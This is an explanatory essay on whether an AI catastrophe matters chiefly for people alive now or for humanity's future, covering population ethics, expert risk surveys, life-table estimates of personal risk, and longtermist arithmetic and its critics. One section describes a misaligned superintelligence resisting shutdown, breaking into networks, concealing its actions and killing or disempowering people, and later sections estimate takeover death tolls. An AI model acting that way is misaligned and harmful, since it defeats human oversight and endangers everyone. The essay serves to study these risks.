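# AI catastrophe as harm to people alive today or as the loss of humanity's future

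## Two ways to count what an AI catastrophe would destroy

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity, or takes lasting control of the world against human wishes. People often disagree about why such an event would be terrible. Some count the people it would kill, about eight billion if nobody survives. Others count mainly the people who would have lived afterwards, over a future that could be vastly longer than history so far. The two counts can lead people to different conclusions about how much risk to accept, how long to wait before building powerful systems, and how much to spend on making them safe.

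The best-known statement of the disagreement concerns nuclear war. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes, from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asks whether the difference between the first and second is larger or smaller than the difference between the second and third.

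Parfit expected most people to say that the first step is larger, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) later found that most do. In a population of eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone adds another 80 million deaths. If only deaths matter, the first step is 99 times as bad as the second.

Parfit nevertheless thought the second difference "very much greater", because the last 80 million deaths would also end humanity's future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were compressed into one day, everything up to now would take about 0.4 seconds (five thousand years out of a billion).

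Parfit assumes, without saying so, that the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild. If they died out, or never recovered beyond a few scattered villages, most of the future would already be lost in the second outcome, and the gap between the second and the third would shrink. Schubert's team lowered the death toll in their version to 80% so that participants would find recovery believable, as Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*.

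Parfit names two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. Others care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would regret the loss of achievements that would have been possible only in later centuries. So a person can agree with Parfit without believing that more happy people is always better.

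Most people's answer reflects the *present-lives view*, that a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to people already alive. Parfit's answer reflects the *long-future view*, that the main loss is the value of all the lives that would otherwise have followed.

### The ethical theories behind the two views

*Person-affecting* theories usually support the present-lives view. They hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. As Elliott Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, many versions start from two intuitive claims. The first is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, since a person who never exists cannot be worse off. Together, these claims imply that a happy life that never begins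 is no loss. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they have not made the world worse in that respect. By the same reasoning, a war that kills everyone takes the rest of their lives from eight billion people, but people who would have been conceived later lose nothing.

On *impersonal* theories, the absence of good future lives is a loss even if nobody is deprived of anything. The most familiar example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. On that theory, the couple's decision does leave some good out of the world, though the burden on the couple of raising a child may outweigh it.

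Thornley has an example that puts numbers on the dispute. A donor has $4,500. Given to the Against Malaria Foundation, it saves a child who goes on to live another 70 good years. Given to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it raises the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Thornley stipulates that a surviving humanity would go on to have 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each. The expected gain from the second gift is then

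10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷ = 10 lives, or about 700 years of life,

which is ten times the gain from the first. Now count only the eight billion people alive today. The same tiny reduction in risk saves 10⁻¹⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ lives, less than a millionth of one life, and the malaria charity wins by a factor of more than a million. Nothing about the world has changed between the two calculations except who gets counted.

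The present-lives view and person-affecting ethics often go together, but they are separate. Someone might focus on present lives only because the far future seems too uncertain to plan for. An impersonal theory leads to the long-future view only if one also believes that the future would be long and good on the whole.

The long-future view is about what is valuable, and *longtermism* adds a claim about what people should do. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose definitions the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* page reproduces, defines it as the view that improving the long-run future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and *strong* longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority. A donor who pays for defences against engineered pandemics chiefly for the sake of people in later centuries is acting on longtermist grounds. Plant, in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The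 Future*, lists the three premises of MacAskill's case: future people count, there could be lots of them, and people now can make their lives go better. Someone could hold the long-future view but reject the third premise, believing that the lost future would be an immense loss that nobody today can do much to prevent.

### Extinction, near-extinction and existential catastrophe

*Extinction* means that no humans are left, as after a pathogen that kills everyone. *Near-extinction* means a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but leaves survivors who could rebuild, such as the war Parfit imagines that kills 99% of people.

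An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. Extinction is the obvious case. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) adds two others: a permanent collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form". Permanent rule by an AI system over a powerless human population could be such a dystopia.

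The exact definition of existential catastrophe remains unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether it should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be *Homo sapiens*. If machines killed every human being and then built a flourishing civilization of their own, humanity in Bostrom's sense would arguably have survived. On the present-lives view, the same event would be eight billion deaths, and the machines' civilization would not compensate for them.

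### How advanced AI could bring this about

*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Developers train an AI system by reinforcing behaviour that scores well rather than by writing out its goals, so the goals that emerge may differ from the ones they intended. Researchers call this mismatch *misalignment*. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can achieve nothing while it is off. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligent one, running as many copies at once, might break into computer networks, acquire money, recruit people, and conceal all of this until nobody could stop it. It could then kill everyone, perhaps with engineered pathogens, or leave people alive without any say in what happens. Either result is an *AI takeover*, meaning that AI systems gain lasting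 control over the world against human wishes. People might also lose control gradually, if governments and companies handed armies, factories and offices over to AI systems and later found that they could not take them back.

Less advanced systems bring dangers too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions AI that spreads the ability to make new bioweapons, vast swarms of autonomous drones, and international tension over AI that sets off a major war. People disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom discusses, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does not commit to a probability and runs the calculations for initial risks from 1% to 99%.

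### Who counts as present

"People who are already alive" is imprecise, because by the time a catastrophe happens, some of today's people will have died and others will have been born. There are at least three candidates for the group that counts: people alive now, people alive when the catastrophe happens, and people who will exist whatever anyone decides.

Philosophers use *presentism* for the view that only harm to people alive now counts. For example, tlevin (2022), in *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, recalls a student who cared about "kids going hungry today" and not about people who might never exist. Taken literally, presentism has odd results. Suppose a builder puts a faulty roof on a primary school, and twenty years later it falls in on a class of six-year-olds. None of those children was alive when the builder did the work, so a strict presentist gives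 their deaths no weight in judging the work.

Counting everyone alive when the event happens includes children born between now and then, and it matches the ordinary meaning of "victim". It still gives no weight to people whom the event prevents from being born.

Thornley uses *necessitarianism* for the restriction to people who will exist whatever anyone decides. For very large decisions, this includes hardly anyone from future generations, even though it seems broader than presentism. The essay *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* explains why. A big policy change alters the daily lives of almost everybody, so different people meet and different couples form. Even couples who would have formed anyway conceive at different moments, from different sperm and egg cells, and so have different children. A decision to ban superintelligence, or to race towards it, would plausibly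 disrupt life on that scale. After a few decades, almost all the young people in a world with the ban would be different individuals from those in a world with the race. The people who exist either way are then roughly those alive today, plus babies already conceived.

Person-affecting views face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a reckless policy leads to a disaster two centuries from now. The people it kills would never have existed under a safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the reckless policy was not worse for them. Parfit was sure there must still be some moral objection to such a policy, and concluded that an act can be wrong even when nobody has a complaint against it. He admitted he had not found the theory that explains why. Some defenders of person-affecting ethics have since developed what Thornley calls "wide" versions, which match people in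 one outcome with different people in the other and compare how well off the two people in each pair are.

How much this matters for AI depends on when a catastrophe happens. If it happens in ten years, some 620 million people will have died in the meantime, at the rate of about 170,000 deaths a day given in Bostrom's 2026 paper. Even if all of them were people alive today, more than nine-tenths of the present eight billion would still be alive when the catastrophe struck. A presentist would leave out only the victims under ten, so counting only victims who are alive today gives much the same total as counting all of them.

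If the catastrophe came in sixty years, a presentist count would cover fewer than half of the people alive today. The median age in the world is a little over 30 and life expectancy at birth is about 73, so half of today's people would be past 90, and nearly all of that half would be dead without great advances in medicine. The people still alive would be old, with much less life left to lose. Someone who is thirty now would lose decades if killed at forty, but only a few years if killed at ninety. Someone who counts everyone alive at the time would still count the loss of a whole world population, including everybody under sixty, none of whom exist yet. On the long-future view, the date makes almost no difference, because sixty years is a tiny fraction of a billion.

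### Holding both views

Accepting one view does not require rejecting the other, although nobody can consistently believe that the missing future is both no loss at all and the greatest loss. The deaths of living people still count under impersonal theories. In the framework of Bostrom's 2012 paper, a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet, so the eight billion deaths count in full, but they are a small part of the total if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks. One can also hold that living people have the stronger claim and that a lost future is a separate loss. Writing about nuclear deterrence, McMahan (1986) weighed the interests of existing people everywhere together with the prospects of future generations when comparing nuclear war with Soviet domination.

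In practice, the two counts often support the same choice. *How important is population ethics* (2014) compares saving 100 million people from malaria, with near certainty, to averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With seven billion people alive, that 10% chance amounts to 700 million expected deaths, so averting the war is better even if only people now living count. If the chance of war is 1%, the expected deaths fall to 70 million, and the present-lives view favours fighting malaria. The long-future view still favours preventing the war, provided the future is large and good. Both views favour preventing the war when its probability is above about 1.4%.

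## The chance that AI kills a person alive today

If only living people count, the danger of an AI catastrophe can be restated as a risk of death, the kind of number that doctors and insurers use. Bostrom treats individual mortality risk as the natural measure on a person-affecting view. Getting there from a headline estimate takes several steps, because a catastrophe "this century" might come after a given person has died of something else, and because it might not kill everybody. For one person,

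risk of being killed by AI = chance that advanced AI arrives while the person is alive × chance that it then causes a disaster × share of people the disaster kills.

If those numbers were 60%, 10% and 50%, the risk would be 3%. Published estimates of "the risk from AI this century" usually combine the first two steps already, so multiplying such an estimate by the chance of arrival would count that chance twice.

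### When advanced AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the panel said about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to beat a very good professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance that they will agree by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

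Those dates may be too late. The same experts' median prediction was that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. Earlier forecasts also shifted to sooner dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in the same team's survey the year before.

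### How likely a disaster is

LEAP's next wave, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe involving AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers for two scenarios. If AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, the median estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before any reached the 10% threshold.

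The panel also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Fifty deaths would be one in 160 million of the world's population, and nearly all of the risk to any one person comes from rare events that would kill far more people.

Other surveys ask about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes outcomes that kill nobody. In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, the median answer was 5% on most wordings and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. On one of the 5% wordings, the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Answers depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question among people attending an event at Harvard University. They had chosen to come to a talk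 on the subject, and AI had advanced in the more than two years since the researchers answered the 2023 survey.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it below 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for the same line of research, put it at 10–20% and 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says 10–25%, and Yudkowsky says above 95%. Some of them mean extinction by "doom" and others include permanent loss of control, so the estimates are not directly comparable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates from 241 models. Models learn from human writing, so their estimates are hardly independent evidence.

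### How many people a takeover would kill

AI systems that held all the power could still leave people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but unlike most estimates, they separate the causes of death.

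The largest cause of death would be industrial expansion. AI systems that expanded their factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a by-product. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually control. A system that cared even slightly about human survival might accept that loss.

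Greenblatt puts the chance of at least this slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that slight concern would not be enough at about 20%, which gives people roughly a 70% chance of being spared for this reason (0.85 × 0.8). Slight concern could fail if the system was impatient, if rival AI systems were racing one another, or if the system never acted on so low a priority. After allowing for stronger concern in some cases, Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone.

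Slight concern gives much less protection during the takeover itself. A weaker AI might find a deadly pandemic the surest way to win, or might kill people afterwards because it could not otherwise be sure of keeping power. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects this fighting to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. An AI might also actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to death, which adds another 4% chance of extinction. The three chances of extinction come to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share is

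0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The 50% is the better number for calculating personal risk because it refers to people now living. For the 25%, Greenblatt counts any extinction within 300 years of the takeover, and someone alive today might well die of old age first.

Nate Soares argues for a much higher figure in *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI with no concern for people could burn the biosphere for energy, or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to kill people, because they could build another superintelligence to compete with it.

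The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply under the essay, put the chance of billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. People spend more than a trillionth of their own resources on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano thought humanity would most likely die after a takeover because of war between AI systems, since a few days' head start could decide a war between two of them, even though it would be worth almost nothing to AI systems as a whole.

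AI systems might also spare people if people had something to offer them. A common objection is that people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this comparison is mostly wrong, because the main obstacle to trading with ants is that nobody can talk to them, whereas AI systems can talk to people. If people could talk to ants, even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful bargain for both sides.

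In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers the arguments that AI would spare humanity because doing so would take few resources or because it would gain from trade. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. That is the same share as $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. Trade doesn't guarantee survival either. The theory of comparative advantage shows that a less productive country can still gain by trading with a more productive one, but it assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars appeared, but owners sent many to slaughter because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

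The Arnault comparison refutes the claim that the solar system's size alone would keep people safe, but not Christiano's argument that an AI might spare people because doing so would take few of its resources and it might care about them slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss that motive in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think very few of the forms that slight concern could take would be the right kind. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first edit people to suit its other tastes, as people might edit painful parasites out of nature. An AI that granted every human wish might kill everyone because one person wished for it.

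The two sides' views are closer than their headline numbers. In the exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but expected it to build a substitute rather than keep the existing humans. They still disagree about whether a weak and misdirected concern would protect people alive today, and nobody has such an AI to examine. Sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. That is a good reason to doubt that industrial expansion makes their death almost certain, though it would do little to protect them in the middle of a war.

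### A 30-year-old and a 75-year-old

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) shows how many of 100,000 newborns would reach each age at 2024 death rates. Of the 98,027 who reach 30, for example, 93,763 reach 50. The table below divides LEAP's 80% chance of AGI by 2100 into four periods with a 20% chance each. The last two columns give the chance, based on the life tables, that an American aged 30 or 75 in 2026 will still be alive in the middle of each period.

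| AGI arrives | Chance | 30-year-old still alive | 75-year-old still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2039 | 20% | 99% | 75% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 96% | 19% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 89% | about 0% |
| 2066–2100 | 20% | 37% | 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding gives the younger person a 64% chance of living to see AGI, and the older person 19%. Now suppose that AGI leads to a takeover with 10% probability, and that a takeover kills half of all people, as Greenblatt guesses. The risks of being killed by AI are

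30-year-old: 64% × 10% × 50% = 3.2%

75-year-old: 19% × 10% × 50% = just under 1%.

The 10% is an assumption, and the results are proportional to it. They also depend on the takeover following AGI immediately. A ten-year delay would lower the younger person's risk only to 2.7%, but the older person's to about 0.3%.

LEAP's catastrophe forecasts provide a rough check, since they already include the chance that the dangerous systems arrive. With the same life table and the same assumption that a catastrophe kills half of all people, the 30-year-old's risk by 2100 is 4% if AI progress is rapid, and the 75-year-old's is 1.3%. If progress is slow, the risks are 0.8% and 0.2%. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of people, which is LEAP's threshold, all four figures would be five times smaller.

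In the rapid scenario, the 30-year-old's risk of dying from AI over the next ten years is about 1.1%, if the danger between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly. By the life table, the chance of dying from anything else before 40 is 1.6%. Road accidents kill roughly 40,000 of 340 million Americans a year, or about 0.12% over ten years, so AI would be about nine times as dangerous as traffic. In the slow scenario, the AI risk is about 0.18%, still somewhat higher than the risk from traffic. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley put the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1% per decade.

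The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* puts the chance of dying within a year at 0.21% for a 30-year-old man and 0.09% for a 30-year-old woman. Rapid AI progress would add about 0.11 percentage points a year to either risk, which is more than the woman's risk from all other causes.

For the 75-year-old, the ten-year risk from AI in the rapid scenario is about 0.9%, not much lower than for the 30-year-old. But the chance of dying of something else before 85 is nearly 38%, about forty times as high. The older person would also lose fewer years by dying. Based on the life expectancies that Arias and colleagues report for ages 35 and 80, ten years of AI risk takes about six months from the 30-year-old's expected lifespan and one month from the 75-year-old's. Both would lose more if AI lengthened lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress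 Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP's forecasters think rapid progress could add about ten years to life expectancy.

### What the numbers can and cannot support

The life table is based on recorded deaths, whereas the AI estimates are judgments about something that has never happened. Giving both as percentages can make them look equally solid. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. With the same timing and death share as in LEAP's rapid scenario, the 30-year-old's risk would be about 8% using the worried experts' estimate and 0.05% using the sceptics'.

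Forecasters' past accuracy does not yet show whose estimates to believe. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the institute has not yet determined whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from everyone else in their views on long-term existential risk. The factors also depend on one another. LEAP's forecasters thought fast progress more dangerous partly because it leaves less time to prepare, so the chance of disaster should be higher if arrival is early. The worked example uses a 10% chance of disaster for every period. It therefore probably understates the older person's share of the risk, because only an early arrival can harm that person.

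A risk of this size can matter a great deal to someone without giving them much selfish reason to work on it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58, writes in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) about the prospect of dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. A 58-year-old American man already has about an 8% chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes, but he can lower it by giving up smoking. He can do very little alone to change what AI companies build. Häggström's proposal is accordingly a collective one, that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

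Suppose a 30-year-old with a 4% risk of being killed by AI spends a whole career on AI safety and reduces the danger by one part in a million. That person's own risk falls by four in a hundred million. Even if dying would mean losing forty years of life, the expected gain is less than a minute. But the work reduces everyone else's risk too. If the average risk among eight billion people is 3%, it saves 240 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.03 × one millionth), all of them people alive today.

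## The argument from the size of the future

The 240 people in that example are all alive today. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Lowering that chance by one part in a million takes off a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom works out what such a reduction is worth if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

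That is a hundred million lives, more than 400,000 times as many as 240. The argument behind the sum has four premises:

1. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
2. Those lives would be good on average.
3. More good lives make the world better.
4. People today can change the chance that those lives happen.

The sum also assumes that a small chance of a huge benefit is worth the benefit multiplied by its probability, so that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people is as good as saving one person for certain.

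### How many lives

Bostrom gets 10¹⁶ lives by assuming that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a hundred years. This leaves out space settlement and conscious minds that run on computers. Estimates that include them are far larger. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives 10⁵² as an example.

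Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, consider a range of futures. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century, there will be 10¹⁴ more lives. If biological humans fill the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶. Nobody knows which future will happen, so the argument uses the expected number of lives, which is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. The largest possibilities dominate this sum. Suppose someone is 99% sure that there will be 10¹⁴ more lives, but sees a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, which makes 10¹⁸. The expected number is then about 10¹⁶, a hundred times the number that person thinks likely. A 50% chance that humanity is about to die out would only halve the expected number.

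Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. They repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who do not want to rely on small chances of highly speculative futures. The lowest figure leaves out space settlement and computer minds entirely. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper also reaches 10¹⁴, by a different calculation that assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth with ten billion lives per century.

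### If the danger never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that many people who make this argument undermine it by also believing that the risk of extinction is high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every later century is about as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably not last long, whatever anyone does now.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works through the case of a 20% risk of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 80%, two centuries 64%, three centuries 51%, and so on. Added together, these chances come to four, so humanity can expect only four more centuries. If it does survive this century, it gets this one plus an expected four more. Halving this century's risk, from 20% to 10%, is therefore worth

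0.10 × 5 = half a century of human life.

Suppose instead that the risk is 2% per century. Surviving this century is then worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk removes only one percentage point, so the gain is again half a century (0.01 × 50). Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth just one century. The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar effect on investment, in which a high risk of extinction makes distant benefits less likely to arrive and so weakens the incentive to invest in them, including by preventing extinction.

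Bostrom's sum counts all 10¹⁶ lives as secured if humanity avoids extinction once. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity must then survive ten million centuries in a row for all those lives to be lived. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity needs a risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists estimate the risk this century at 15–20%, some 100,000 times higher.

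The same paper recalculates the cost-effectiveness of a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing pandemics. In one of the original models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. With a 20% total risk of extinction per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because another catastrophe would probably soon end the future that the spending had protected. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

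One reply is that later centuries could be worth much more than this one. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates include an Earth where computer minds live 10¹⁴ lives per century, ten thousand times their figure for biological humans. Just a few such centuries would contain an enormous number of lives, though humanity would have to survive long enough to reach that stage.

The more common reply is that the danger is temporary. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long and healthy life ahead after Sunday, should do almost anything to survive the weekend. If the 20% daily risk lasted all year, death would be practically certain, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time left. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when a 20% risk per century lasts for only two centuries. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life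 if the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, and 160 centuries if it falls to 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century.

Thorstad doubts three common reasons for expecting the risk to fall so far. People may become wiser, but nobody has explained how they would become wise enough. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but some safety technology is dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

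A fourth reason, which Thorstad mentions but leaves unanswered, is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Humanity might also face the danger from building superintelligence only once, rather than every century, if the first such system is safe and can prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. This is speculative, but so is the assumption that the risk will stay at 20% for thousands of years.

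*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Even a little doubt makes a great difference. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will always be 20% per century, but sees a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after this century. Surviving this century is then worth about

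0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000 centuries.

Thorstad's arithmetic is correct if the risk is constant. But it implies a short expected future only if we are almost certain that the risk will stay high.

### Whether the lives would be good

Greaves and MacAskill assume that future people will on average have lives well worth living. If the average life contained more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction would do harm, and the harm would be greater the longer humanity survived. People who doubt this assumption can point to wars, slavery, and the billions of animals in factory farms.

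The case for work on AI does not depend entirely on this assumption. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligence to take over the world and then hands power to an AI with the same goals. The population could be huge with or without the dictator, so preventing the takeover changes how well people live rather than how many of them there are. Someone who expects the future to be bad still has a reason to make it less bad, but their only reason to stop an asteroid from killing everyone would be to save the people alive at the time.

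### Whether more good lives make the world better

On person-affecting theories, the third premise is false because people who never exist lose nothing. The 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate and the 10²⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's therefore count for nothing on these theories.

The view that a new happy life adds no value has trouble with some simple cases. Suppose a couple can remain childless, have a daughter with a good life, or have the same daughter and give her a free operation that makes her life even better. On this view, remaining childless is exactly as good as having the daughter, with or without the operation. So it should make no difference whether she has the operation, although it makes her life better.

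A defender can reply that outcomes with different people in them cannot be compared, so having no child is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as having one. But then a future full of flourishing people cannot be called better than a future full of different people in misery. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes such theories implausible. "Wide" person-affecting theories allow the comparison, and they usually imply, as total utilitarianism does, that an AI dictatorship over a large population would be terrible.

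Miserable lives cause another problem. Most people think it would be bad to create a child who would live in constant agony. If miserable lives count against the future and happy lives never count in its favour, a future with a billion happy people for every miserable one is worse than no future at all.

These cases make it hard to give happy future lives no weight, but they do not show that creating a life is as good as saving one. Even if creating a life were a thousand times less valuable, creating Bostrom's hundred million lives would be worth as much as saving 100,000 people, a large benefit for such a small reduction in risk.

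People can also give later lives less weight simply because they are later. If this discount is 1% a year, the whole future of a steady population counts for about as much as its next hundred years would with no discount. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind defeats their argument. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, since a painful disease is no less painful in the year 3000.

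### Whether anyone can change the odds

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the long future with spending on mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next hundred years, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, or 10⁻¹² per $100. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100 for AI and for two other dangers.

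| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate of the future's size, mosquito nets save more lives than work on asteroids or pandemics, but AI safety is still 4,000 times better than the nets. But the AI figures are the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill had no hard evidence for the effect of the $1 billion, and they wrote when the one major foundation that focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. Later money usually achieves less, because donors fund the best projects first. The case also depends on AI being dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential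 risk of this century, so doubts about the danger from AI weaken the argument for longtermism as well.

Even well-chosen projects might have unexpected effects. In the Middle Ages, people who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and would hardly have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. Greaves and MacAskill reply that research on AI safety only has to be more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. That is reasonable to believe about most such research, but its effects a thousand years later are harder to be sure about.

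In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks how long the benefit of preventing extinction would last. Humanity might die out anyway a few thousand years later, or another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilization in its place if it had died out earlier. Tarsney compares two gifts of $1 million. Spending the money on public health provides about 10,000 years of healthy life, while spending it on preventing extinction raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney chose this very low number by assuming that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance by one percentage point.

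Suppose that people stay on Earth and enjoy six billion years of healthy life between them each year. If *r* is the chance per year of an event that cancels the benefit, the second gift is worth about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ *r* years of healthy life.

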